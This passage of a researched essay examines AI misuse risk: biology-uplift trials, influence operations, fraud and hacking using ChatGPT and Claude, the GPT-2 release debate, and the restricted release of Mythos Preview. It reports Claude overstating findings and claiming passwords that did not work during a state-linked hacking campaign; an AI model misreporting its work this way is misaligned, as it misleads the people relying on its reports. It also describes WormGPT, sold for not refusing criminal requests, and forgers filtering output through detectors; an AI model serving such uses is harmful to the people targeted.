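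Partial progress gives more reason for concern than the completion rates do. People with the models got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Of these people, 69 percent grew cells successfully, compared with 55 percent of those without the models (p = 0.059), and they did so about six days sooner. With more time, some of them might have completed more tasks. The models helped much less with assembling DNA, where they often recommended the wrong sequences and materials.

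In a separate survey, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12 percent of participants without AI and 27 percent with it would complete the core sequence, overestimating both the novices' ability and the benefit of AI. Hong and colleagues suggest that biology benchmarks mislead partly because experts write the questions. Unlike an expert, a novice may not know what to ask or notice a wrong answer. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows what the hands should do. The participants may also have used the models badly, since four in ten of those with access never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

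The trial is therefore good evidence about ordinary novices in mid-2025 but poor evidence about the worst case. Participants had an easier task than a real attacker in one respect, because they did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. But they lacked newer models, specialized biology software and skilled help with using AI. An attacker could choose the best tools available, and by the end of 2026 all the models in the trial were at least a year old.

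Anthropic also tests how much a model helps experts. The higher of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-2, covers the development of novel weapons. Anthropic concluded in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that the model had not reached this threshold. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results of an exercise in which teams worked with the model for up to 16 hours on scenarios about rare earths and about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5, an earlier model. Yet no report from this exercise or previous ones had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model reviewed literature and did calculations well, but it overestimated how new its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered.

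Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in time without Mythos 5.2. This evidence would be stronger if other teams had attempted the same task without the model. In Hong and colleagues' trial, people without the models grew more confident over the weeks that AI would have helped them, while those who had the models grew less confident that it helped. Users' impressions are therefore an uncertain measure of uplift. The graders' figure of 15 days is also an estimate rather than a measured difference.

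The blogger agrees that Mythos 5.2 fell short of CB-2 but objects that Anthropic does not state what score would have reached it. Each new model does a little better, and without a score fixed in advance, Anthropic has to decide each time whether the increase is enough. A team could earn a 4 for feasibility with a plan that would not work in a laboratory, so a fixed score would be an imperfect test, but it would at least let outsiders check whether Anthropic had applied the same standard to each model.

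## What happened after models were released

Estimating a model's misuse risk before release partly means predicting what strangers will do with it. Enough time has passed since 2019 to compare several of these predictions with what happened.

### OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-2

While OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, its staff watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organizing hate movements. Solaiman and colleagues treated public discussion as an early sign of what people might be building in private. They saw people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, which rely on volume because most messages fail. But they found no code or documentation for a working tool and concluded that amateurs were a less immediate threat than OpenAI had thought. In November 2019, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

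This method works only if malicious people talk in public, and a government agency or a careful criminal has good reason not to. Even an amateur like Max Weiss could submit a large number of machine-written comments on Medicaid without mentioning it on a forum.

Bayes' rule shows how much a finding of no misuse should change an estimate. Let p be the probability of serious hidden misuse before anyone looks, and d the chance that monitoring would catch it if it existed. If the monitoring never raises a false alarm, then

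P(misuse | nothing found) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Suppose p, the probability of misuse, is 30 percent. If monitoring would catch the misuse one time in five, finding nothing lowers the probability only to about 26 percent (0.24/0.94). If it would catch it nine times in ten, the probability falls to about 4 percent (0.03/0.73). These figures are invented, but the first case is closer to OpenAI's monitoring of governments and the second to its monitoring of amateurs who use forums. Watching for longer helps little with a group that never posts on the forums, because each month of monitoring misses it for the same reason.

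OpenAI also could not see what people did with the copies of GPT-2 they had downloaded. It could, however, read the requests people sent to ChatGPT, the chatbot it launched in late 2022. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024. These reports are much better evidence than the forum monitoring, but they cover only operations that OpenAI caught, and they include people who use another developer's model only by chance. The company also has an interest in showing that its monitoring works and that its models add little to what criminals can do.

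### The forecast of 2023

*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, the joint study by OpenAI, Stanford and Georgetown, appeared shortly after ChatGPT. It drew on a workshop of 30 experts in October 2021 and concluded with high confidence that language models would be useful for influence operations, meaning covert or deceptive attempts to influence an audience's opinions. Cheaper text would attract new propagandists and give an advantage to firms that produce propaganda for hire. Operators would post on a larger scale, afford to tailor messages to individuals, and perhaps use chatbots to argue with people one at a time. Foreign propagandists would write more fluently. Campaigns might also be harder to discover, because a model can write new text for every post.

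The study did not forecast how many people such campaigns would persuade. It also left open whether propagandists would adapt small models and when easy-to-use tools for generating text would become publicly available. ChatGPT was already such a tool when the study came out.

### What propagandists used the models for

DCWeekly, a website with ties to Russia, posed as an American news outlet. In 2023 it began using a language model, apparently OpenAI's GPT-3, to rewrite articles from other sources. In *Generative propaganda* (PNAS Nexus, 2025), Morgan Wack and colleagues compared the site's output before and after it adopted the model, and had survey participants read articles from both periods. The site published more articles, on a wider range of subjects, and the new ones were about as persuasive as the old.

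This supports the 2019 argument about cost, since the site produced more without becoming less persuasive. It is weaker evidence that the model caused the whole increase, because the operators might have expanded anyway. The survey measured the reactions of people the researchers had asked to read the articles, so it could not show how many people found the site on their own and believed it.

OpenAI's reports cover many more campaigns, in less depth. They generally refer to ChatGPT without giving the model version, so outsiders cannot relate a campaign's results to model size. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes operators, probably in China, who had ChatGPT translate Chinese articles into Spanish and expand them. News sites in Peru, Mexico and Ecuador published the resulting articles, which criticized the United States. At least one site labeled an article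 as sponsored, so the operators may have paid for some of the placements. The operators also used ChatGPT to write short English comments attacking a Chinese dissident, but almost nobody responded to them.

The forecast about propaganda for hire has held up fairly well. A contractor in Pakistan helped run a campaign in Argentina on behalf of an alleged Russian cult leader, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) attributes one set of accounts to a private Chinese company that probably worked for provincial governments. Newcomers are less evident. Several operators belonged to networks that researchers had been tracking before the operators used ChatGPT. However, a newcomer running an open-weight model on his own computer would not show up in OpenAI's records.

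Models helped foreigners write more fluently. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. Its Russian promoters told ChatGPT to remove any sign in their posts that they were Russian. The institute's website, whose text did not come from ChatGPT, called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition "the Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for traffic light.

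But using a model on someone else's server made some campaigns easier to discover. OpenAI began by investigating the institute's social media posts and ended up exposing the whole operation. In other cases, operators pasted their internal progress reports into the model for editing. Some tried to hide their use of AI by removing the dashes that ChatGPT often uses, and one Iranian operator apparently rewrote articles before publishing them. These changes may fool a reader or a detector, but they do not hide the original request from OpenAI.

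Such campaigns have used other companies' models too. Africtelegraph's *Anthropic démantèle une opération d'influence liée aux Émirats* reports that Anthropic removed an account used to direct nearly 300 social media profiles against the Muslim Brotherhood. Anthropic linked the operation to Emirati officials "with a high degree of confidence".

### How far the campaigns spread

OpenAI rates campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. A Category 1 campaign stays on one platform and gets no attention outside it. In Category 4, mainstream media have published the campaign's material. OpenAI gave its first rating of 5 in October 2026, in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*.

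| Campaign | Reported | Main use of ChatGPT | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese articles in Latin American media | Feb. 2025 | Translating and expanding articles | 4 |
| Iranian websites and X accounts | Feb. 2025 | Tweets and articles | Low 2 |
| Defense of an alleged cult leader in Argentina | Feb. 2026 | Articles and comments | Low 4 |
| Russian articles about African politics | Feb. 2026 | Articles and posts | Low 4 |
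| Russian "Rybar" network | Feb. 2026 | Posts and translations | High 3 |
| Chinese posts on US data centers and tariffs | June 2026 | Comments and images | 1 |
| International Burke Institute | Aug. 2026 | Promotional posts | Low 3 |
| Russian-run research center in Latin America | Oct. 2026 | Internal reports | 5 |
| Iranian fake journalists | Oct. 2026 | Articles and comments | 4 for articles, 2 for comments |

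The campaigns that rated 4 or 5 got their material into established media, while those that only posted on social media mostly reached few people. CoinGape, a cryptocurrency news site, reports in *OpenAI Bans Russia and Iran-Linked Accounts Over Secret Influence Operations* that OpenAI made the same observation across 30 influence operations since early 2024.

One case separates the effect of a text from that of its distribution unusually well. An operator in the Rybar network had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. The most successful got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least successful got 57 views on an account with 827. The sample is small and the tweets' wording differed, but a better model could hardly have helped the weakest tweet as much as a popular account would have.

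Views are a poor measure of influence. An operation that OpenAI calls Stop News got about 255,000 views on YouTube for videos presented by an AI newsreader, but OpenAI saw no evidence that anyone had shared the videos or that the media had cited them.

The campaign with the highest rating seems to have depended least on machine-written propaganda. Russian operators ran a fake research institute in Latin America, the Social Research Center. They hired local people, who apparently did not know who they were working for. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that these employees, not an AI model, seem to have produced much of what the center published. The operators used ChatGPT mainly for internal reports, according to Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda*, but also to write forged documents and scripts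 for fake audio recordings.

Some of these fakes had visible consequences. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, the operators spread a recording in which a supposed water company official said the government was about to cut off La Paz's water supply. The government had to issue a denial, according to *OpenAI*, an account of the report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. A person could, however, write the script for such a recording in a few minutes. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* adds that the operators asked ChatGPT to find events they could take credit for without having been involved, so their own reports are unreliable evidence of what they achieved.

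According to Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations*, OpenAI concluded that AI had made these groups faster and more fluent but that their methods largely resembled those of earlier campaigns. "It's new tools to do the same old job," Ben Nimmo, an investigator at the company, had told the Florida television station WPTV a year earlier.

Machine-written propaganda may still be persuasive despite the low ratings. In the laboratory, people who talked with a chatbot for several minutes changed their opinions, but most of these campaigns posted short comments that few people saw. Some may also have failed because somebody stopped them. The operators of a Chinese campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi admitted in their own report that platforms had removed almost 200 of their accounts within days. That protection may already have weakened.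 Myers, in *Tech giants try to stem flow of US midterm election disinformation*, writes that Meta and other platforms scaled back their trust and safety teams in the years after the 2018 midterm elections, while OpenAI and Anthropic set up their own election monitoring centers before the US vote in November 2026.

### Fraud

The Breakout Scale is little use for fraud, because a swindler does not need a large audience. OpenAI describes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, that advertised a fake dating service to Indonesian men. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist greeted the victims, and people using ChatGPT then pressed them for larger and larger payments. The scammers' own messages suggest they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI could not verify this. In this case, the 2023 forecast of one-to-one chatbots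 came true in fraud.

A second group posed as law firms that could recover scam victims' money. It had ChatGPT produce fake bar association cards, but its most common request was for translation. The romance scammers also used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers. A model can be useful for this without writing better than a person, as long as it is cheaper than an interpreter and available at any hour.

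The models do not always succeed at this either. In a similar scam that OpenAI reported in 2025, some targets recognized the fraud, while other conversations mentioned payments of thousands of dollars. The total losses may be large, but none of these cases shows how much the same people would have stolen without a model, so the marginal risk remains unknown. Romance scams are much older than AI, and OpenAI thinks their success depended heavily on the choice of targets and advertising.

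### Hacking

The evidence on hacking has changed faster. In early 2025 OpenAI banned accounts with possible links to North Korean hackers, and found that its models had refused their requests or offered nothing new. That October it still had no evidence of "novel offensive capabilities" from its models, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Bans China-Linked ChatGPT Accounts Over Suspected Surveillance Misuse*.

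The following month Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to attack about 30 organizations. By Anthropic's estimate, the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and people stepped in at only a few points. The attackers broke into a small number of the targets. Claude sometimes overstated its findings and reported obtaining passwords that did not work, so the attackers still had to check its results. The model mostly added labor and speed. Outside experts complained that Anthropic had published too little technical evidence for anyone to confirm the account.

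A year later, Google's security analysts described something similar in a report summarized by the Indian news outlet ETV Bharat. In at least one case, an automated system turned a newly published software fix into a working attack within hours, without human help. The analysts counted 22 attacks on previously unknown flaws in August 2026, compared with a monthly average of 8 in 2025. Nobody has shown how much of that increase is due to AI. Most attackers still relied on stolen passwords and out-of-date software. After two fixes were released in October, hundreds of fake AI-generated attack programs appeared online, and security staff had to check them.

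### Small models and open weights

WormGPT, a chatbot advertised on a hacking forum in 2023, came close to the simple public tool that OpenAI had feared in 2019. Its seller reportedly built it on GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021 with 6 billion parameters, about four times as many as the largest GPT-2 and one twenty-ninth as many as GPT-3. WormGPT's main attraction was that it did not refuse criminal requests.

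SlashNext, a security company, tried WormGPT and obtained a convincing email that pressed an employee to pay a fake invoice. As with the samples from 2019, we can't infer the success rate or the number of victims from one good email. The claim about GPT-J is also hard to verify, since someone selling to criminals may misdescribe his product. The case is good evidence that criminals wanted such a tool, but we can learn little from it about how much harm a 6 billion parameter model did.

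Chinese users had ChatGPT correct the code for a surveillance tool that would search social media for posts about protests in the West. The code most often named Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model than GPT-3, as the model that would analyze the posts. OpenAI could not tell whether anyone had used the tool. But sorting posts by subject is much easier than writing persuasive ones, and a small model can do it cheaply for very large numbers of posts.

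ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign against Takaichi, but the campaign went ahead. The request came in October 2025 from a user linked to Chinese law enforcement. Some weeks later, the same user asked ChatGPT to edit a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI found matching posts online that its models had apparently not written. The user's reports also described a much larger effort, with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, that ran open-weight models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on its own computers. OpenAI does not know which model, if any, wrote the posts about Takaichi. The posts had almost no effect, and none of the YouTube videos OpenAI found had more than four views.

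Chinese operators do not always choose Chinese models. Those who attacked American data centers in 2026 used ChatGPT, and OpenAI could not determine why. Convenience may matter to operators as much as text quality.

### The 2019 worry in hindsight

Jack Clark, OpenAI's head of policy in 2019, revisited the GPT-2 decision in an essay five years later, when he was working at Anthropic. Willison (2024) quotes him in *GPT-2 five years later*. Clark still thought that forecasts of AI risk would eventually come true if the forecasters understood the technology, but that he and others had a poor record of predicting when the harms would occur and how large and severe they would be. He called this "a big problem" when people use such forecasts to justify policy now.

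For example, he himself forecast in February 2019 that disinformation could follow within one or two years if the technology matured. DCWeekly, the earliest of the campaigns described above, adopted a language model about four years later. Earlier campaigns may have gone unnoticed, so the true delay could be shorter.

OpenAI's announcement named four kinds of misuse, and people have since used language models for all of them. But the worry about GPT-2 itself looks much weaker. None of the campaigns above used it, and Willison notes that by 2024 anyone could train a comparable model for around $20.

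The effect on propaganda has so far been smaller than the headlines of 2019 suggested. The need to write text rarely held propaganda campaigns back, and cheaper text did little for operators who had no audience. This judgment is based on what investigators could find, and they have measured views and press coverage far more often than changes of opinion. There is evidence of real losses from fraud, but no good estimate of how much language models contributed to them.

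OpenAI's list did not include automated hacking, where newer models seem to have added the most, or the surveillance of protesters. Both depend on abilities other than writing convincing prose, so OpenAI could not have detected them with the reader surveys it relied on in 2019.

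## Whether to hold a model back when the risk is uncertain

Developers have to decide whether to publish a model even when their forecasts of misuse are as unreliable as OpenAI's were in 2019. The case for holding back GPT-2 was that nobody could recall published weights, that a delay would give people time to study the model and prepare for it, and that restraint would set a precedent for more dangerous models. Critics attacked each claim within days of the announcement.

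### Waiting to learn more

A developer that withholds a model can still publish it later, so waiting is worth something if the developer may learn enough to change its mind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model would bring $2 million in benefits but has a 10 percent chance of also causing $10 million in damage. Publishing at once is worth $1 million on average. Now suppose a study would show for certain whether the model is dangerous, but waiting for it would cost $300,000 in delayed benefits. The developer would then publish only if the model was safe, which makes waiting worth $1.5 million (0.9 × $2 million − $300,000). If the study would detect only half of dangerous models, waiting is worth $1.1 million, only $100,000 more than publishing at once. If it would reveal nothing, the developer loses $300,000 by waiting.

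By this reasoning, OpenAI's delay was useful for judging amateurs, whose forums it could watch, and much less so for judging governments.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, had helped develop the methods behind such models. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, published the day after the announcement, Howard (2019) compared immediate publication to revealing a software flaw before anyone has had time to prepare. He wrote that language researchers had warned about machine-written disinformation before, but people rarely took such warnings seriously until they saw the technology working, so a few months' notice would help.

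Howard also thought that the hardest part of an invention is often showing that it can be done. If he was right, OpenAI had already helped rivals and propagandists by announcing GPT-2, and it could not take back the announcement either.

### Public awareness as a defense

Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher and an editor of the online magazine The Gradient, argued for publication in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He distinguished destructive technologies from deceptive ones. A bomb kills people whether or not they know about it, so society has to restrict access to the materials and instructions. A deceptive technology loses most of its power once people know what it can do. Stalin could fool people by erasing his enemies from photographs because few knew that photographs could be altered. Photoshop has done little damage because everyone knows about it. Zhang expected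 people to become skeptical of machine-written text in the same way, and sooner if artists and hobbyists could use the model to make things the public would see. Publication would also let other researchers check OpenAI's claims and build on its work.

Zhang added that GPT-2's text was too incoherent for anyone to misuse directly. He weakened this point after Alec Radford of OpenAI told him that his article linked to the wrong samples. Zhang conceded in a correction that the unselected samples were much closer in quality to the hand-picked ones.

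Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, replied in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). He doubted the comparison with Photoshop because people use pictures mainly to support what they say in words. They can learn to distrust pictures, but distrusting all writing by strangers would change how they use the internet. Websites could verify every user's identity, but users would lose their anonymity. People could listen only to those they already trust, which would create echo chambers. They could also write longer posts, which were harder for GPT-2 to imitate, but few people want to write at length every time they comment.

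Zelikman was most worried about astroturfing. Someone had sent the US Federal Communications Commission many fake comments in favor of ending net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. The comments were easy to spot because their wording was nearly identical. GPT-2 could word each one differently at almost no cost.

Later events support parts of both arguments. Max Weiss's Medicaid comments passed for human ones that October, as Zelikman had feared. Zhang was right that machine-written propaganda would do less damage than the headlines suggested, but public skepticism was probably not the main reason. Most of the campaigns OpenAI later exposed failed to attract an audience, and in the research Hackenburg and colleagues cite, people found messages just as persuasive when they were labeled as AI-written.

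Zhang and Zelikman were closer on what OpenAI should do. Zhang would have accepted a short delay if OpenAI had committed to a date. Zelikman would have supported a delay of a fixed number of months if he had thought lawmakers and researchers could respond in that time. He also wanted nonprofit institutions to get the model under contract for specific research.

### Releasing GROVER to help defenders

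Rowan Zellers, who led the work on the news-writing model GROVER, argued that defenders needed the generator. In The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* (2019), he reported that GROVER could distinguish its own articles from human ones with 92 to 97 percent accuracy, depending on what the forger did to avoid detection. It also recognized 96 percent of GPT-2's news articles without having been trained on GPT-2's text.

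Zellers thought GROVER posed little danger for the time being. Propaganda has to convey a particular message and needs a suitable headline, date and author, so a forger would still have a lot of work to do. The largest version had cost only $35,000 to train, and a serious adversary could afford to train a bigger one.

Even so, Zellers's team at first published only the code and the smaller models. Researchers had to apply for the largest, and more than 30 teams received it. Zellers found it slow to check the applicants and was uncomfortable that his team had made up the rules by itself. He suggested that reviewers of a paper could study a small version and vote on whether to release the large one.

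This arrangement gave outside researchers much of what they needed without giving the weights to everyone. Some detection research needed only samples of a model's text. OpenAI used samples from GPT-2 to build its best detector from a different model, RoBERTa, and the detector was about as accurate as GROVER.

A published detector can also help forgers, who can use it to filter their output and post only the articles it misses. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) reports that when GROVER's developers used the detector to discard the articles it recognized, the remaining ones were harder to detect unless the developers retrained it on many new examples.

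### Copies of GPT-2

OpenAI could delay access to GPT-2 only until somebody else published an equivalent model. Howard estimated what it would cost to train one, based on the previous model in the series, which had taken OpenAI a month on eight graphics processors. GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so he assumed that it would need 80 processors for a month. Renting ten servers with eight processors each would cost about $50,000, or perhaps $100,000 with trial and error. Someone willing to wait ten months could instead buy eight processors and a machine to run them for about $20,000.

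Howard took this to mean that OpenAI was withholding the model mainly from people with little money. He thought the most likely abuser was a foreign government expanding its existing disinformation campaigns, which a cost of $100,000 would not stop. Withholding the model would also leave people trying to resist such campaigns with fewer tools and less understanding of the threat. But Howard expected misuse to come sooner if OpenAI published the model, and he did not know whether that would be worse than weaker defenses.

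Connor Leahy, a student, trained a 1.5 billion parameter model on processors that Google lent him for free, spending about 200 hours and several hundred euros of his own. In June 2019 he announced that he would publish it on 1 July and asked people to argue with him first. He still planned to publish after talking with OpenAI's researchers, but a conversation with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute persuaded him not to. Leahy came to believe that researchers needed to get into the habit of respecting each other's safety concerns before anyone built a truly dangerous model, even if some of those concerns turned out to be wrong.

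Leahy's copy of GPT-2 was also much worse than he had thought. Perplexity, a common measure of text prediction, is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. *Addendum: Evaluation of My Model* (2019) reports a perplexity of 109 on LAMBADA for Leahy's model, compared with 8.6 for GPT-2. He had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI, but differences in the training settings had made his model worse. He thought it less dangerous than even the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download. He still kept it private, partly because somebody might have used it as a shortcut to a better model. His decision shows that a norm can restrain someone who disagrees with it at first, though keeping the model private probably prevented little or no harm.

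Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University with no previous experience in language modeling, replicated GPT-2 that summer. They adapted GROVER's code and rebuilt OpenAI's collection of web pages from links on Reddit. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, valued the computing at about $50,000, the same as Howard's basic estimate, though Google provided it. Their model predicted text about as well as GPT-2 on most of the standard datasets they tried. They published the weights to show that OpenAI's strategy depended on replication being difficult when it hardly was, and because they considered such models the best tools for countering machine-written text. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

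The students' model was public by 29 August 2019, 196 days after OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI released its own on day 264, so for at least 68 days it was withholding a model when anyone could download a similar one. Nobody had compared how convincing readers found the two models' text, so the copy may have been somewhat less convincing, but the students' test results suggest it was close. GROVER's release probably helped the copy appear sooner, since the students had reused its code. One developer's decision to publish can therefore reduce the protection that another gets from waiting.

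### What a delay is worth

A delay is worth the harm it prevents until an equivalent model appears, minus the benefits and defensive research lost in the meantime. If D is the length of the delay and T is the time until someone else publishes an equivalent, both in months, then

value of delay = (h − b − r) × min(D, T) + P

Here h is the harm prevented each month, b the ordinary benefits lost, and r the value of the defensive research that people could not do. P is the lasting value of the preparations people make because they were warned. Only the shorter of D and T counts, because malicious and honest users can both switch to an equivalent model once one appears.

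Suppose, using invented numbers, that each month of a nine-month delay prevents $100,000 of harm but loses $30,000 in benefits and $40,000 in research. If an equivalent model appears after six months, the last three months add nothing, and the delay is worth $180,000 plus P, the value of the preparations. If the lost research is instead worth $90,000 a month, the delay loses $120,000 unless P makes up for it. The harm prevented, h, should not include harm from anyone who can train a similar model, since withholding the weights does not stop them. For GPT-2, that excludes harm from the governments Howard worried about most.

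Shevlane and Dafoe object to one part of this reasoning. They think researchers should ignore the likelihood that someone else will publish, and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. If five laboratories each publish because they expect another to, they make their prediction come true. A laboratory that waits may also persuade others to wait, which lengthens T.

Withholding a model is less effective when more groups could publish a copy. Suppose each group that could make a copy has a 90 percent chance of holding it back, independently of the others. The chance that all of them hold back is 73 percent with three groups, but only 12 percent with 20. In 2019 a couple of students could copy GPT-2, so OpenAI could not expect everyone to follow its example. The argument for withholding is stronger for models that only a few companies can afford to train.

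Some people who doubted the delay still saw value in the precedent. Chip Huyen, an engineer at the processor company Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that staged release did little for a model so easy to copy but might be useful for future ones. Zelikman thought it was better to develop rules with a model whose consequences were limited than to wait for a dangerous one. For several years, however, few developers followed OpenAI's example. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* (2026), the industry settled on testing models, adding safeguards and then releasing them.

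### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Many arguments for publishing GPT-2 and similar models came from computer security, where researchers usually reveal software flaws after giving the maker time to fix them. Richard Socher of Salesforce, for example, first criticized OpenAI's delay because he thought such models were not dangerous. When he released his own company's model, he accepted that there were dangers but argued, by comparison with computer security, that they were a reason for openness.

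Shevlane and Dafoe examined whether the comparison holds. Publication helps attackers if they can use what they read and would not have obtained it otherwise. It helps defenders only if the same is true of them, a good defense exists, and they can deploy it widely enough.

| Question | Flaw in a program | Text that deceives people |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a good defense? | Usually a fix, often within weeks | Detectors that make mistakes, warnings to readers |
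| Can defenders spread it? | Often by automatic update | Platforms have to adopt it, or many people have to change their habits |
| Would attackers get the knowledge anyway? | Often, since flaws are fairly easy to find | Some governments might, but many other groups lack the skill or computing power |
| Would defenders get it anyway? | Not always, because many flaws are hidden | Probably, since large platforms employ AI researchers |

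Other fields have had flaws that were hard to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how someone with an ordinary key to a building could work out the master key. The only complete fix was to replace the locks, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Deceptive AI can be even harder to defend against, because it exploits habits that people have good reason to keep. Criminals once used artificial speech to imitate a company's chief executive on the phone. This worked because people recognize one another by voice, and an update can't change that habit.

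Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will increase misuse on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research does. They leave out the other benefits of publication, such as economic growth and scientific progress, which could still outweigh the extra misuse. Their framework also shows only whether publication increases or decreases misuse, not by how much. For GPT-2, the harm seems to have been small either way.

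Publishing a discovery is likely to help most the people who are skilled enough to use it but could not have made it themselves. A paper's ideas are therefore most useful to teams that were almost able to develop them, while a model's weights are most useful to people who cannot afford to train it. OpenAI published the ideas behind GPT-2 and withheld the weights, so skilled and well-funded groups lost little.

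### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but, because of the model's hacking abilities, gave it only to selected organizations through a program called Project Glasswing. According to The Decoder, eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, would use it to find and fix software flaws, and more than 40 other organizations also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. It planned to develop safeguards on a less dangerous model before widely releasing models of this class. By November it was offering such a model, Fable 5.2, to everyone, with filters on hacking requests.

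Anthropic had much better evidence of danger than OpenAI had in 2019. Its model Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks, while its predecessor, Opus 4.6, produced two in several hundred attempts.

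The comparison with software flaws also fits this model far better than it fits GPT-2, because this model's danger comes from software flaws, which defenders can fix. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, reportedly used its early access to find and fix 271 flaws. These fixes belong to P in the formula. They will still protect users when a rival publishes a similar model, whereas delaying GPT-2 produced nothing as lasting.

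In *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier credits Anthropic for its restraint but criticizes how it went about it. His first complaint recalls the cherry-picked samples of 2019. Anthropic published its most impressive finds and reported that security contractors agreed with 89 percent of the model's severity ratings, but it did not say how often the model reported flaws that did not exist. Similar models that find nearly every real flaw also report plausible ones in code that programmers have already fixed. If a model produces thousands of false alarms, experts have to sort through them, so it would be less useful to an unskilled attacker.

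Schneier also thinks that about 50 organizations are too few. Starting with the makers of the most widely used software made sense, since they could fix the most important flaws first, but they know little about medical devices, industrial controls or the software of regional banks. The model by itself probably does worst on these unfamiliar systems, but an attacker who understands one of them could make up for that. He wants Anthropic to give access to academics and specialists in these fields, and he objects to a private company deciding alone whose systems get protected first. With broader access, people would find more flaws, but each additional user is another way for the model to leak or reach an attacker.

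Anthropic's head start also depends on how soon others catch up. Logan Graham of Anthropic told Axios that other companies would release models with similar powers in six to 18 months. Epoch AI has estimated that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If that gap applied to hacking, anyone could have had an equivalent model by about August 2026, without a company's filters or monitoring. But Epoch AI's estimate is for general ability, which may be a poor guide to hacking ability, and the companies Graham was talking about might restrict access too.

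Schneier reports that the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, public models. This suggests that Anthropic's lead may have been shorter than its announcement implied, although a flaw is usually easier to find once someone has described it.

### How long to give defenders

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, try to calculate how long a head start defenders should get. They treat a model's release as a game with three players. A laboratory decides whether to give a new model to everyone, to nobody, or to defenders some weeks before everyone else. An attacker and a defender then race over each software flaw. The attacker has to find the flaw and write a working attack, while the defender has to find it and write, test and send out a fix. Users then take about nine weeks to install the fix. The attacker can also find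 the flaw by studying the fix.

At each step, a player has a fixed chance of success per week, which depends on the model he is using. If the chance is κ, the step takes 1/κ weeks on average. For Mythos Preview, the researchers put the weekly chance at 31 percent for finding a flaw, 26 percent for writing an attack, 31 percent for writing a fix and 37 percent for testing it. The figures for Opus 4.6 are 22, 14, 24 and 29 percent. Sending out the fix takes one more week. Adding up the steps for a single flaw, and ignoring attacks copied from fixes, gives these average times:

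| Who has Mythos Preview | Attack ready | Fix sent out |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (both sides use Opus 4.6) | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Everyone | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defenders only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving the model to everyone speeds up both attackers and defenders, but it doubles the attacker's lead from about one and a half weeks to three. The fix comes first only when defenders alone have the model. In the full game, which includes attacks copied from fixes, the best head start for defenders was 12 weeks for a single flaw and 24 weeks for two simultaneous flaws. With two flaws, the 24-week head start cut the frequency of attacks by about a fifth compared with immediate public release.

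The ranking of the three options is better supported than the number of weeks. Landolt and colleagues estimated the weekly chances by having GPT-5.1 play five security experts, who based their estimates on test results. When the researchers varied these estimates within the simulated experts' range of disagreement, a head start remained the best choice in 80 to 95 percent of cases, depending on the models compared. But the best length for the head start depends on what each week of delay costs the laboratory. The researchers had no data on that, so they chose a value, and they warn against reading the result as a precise duration.

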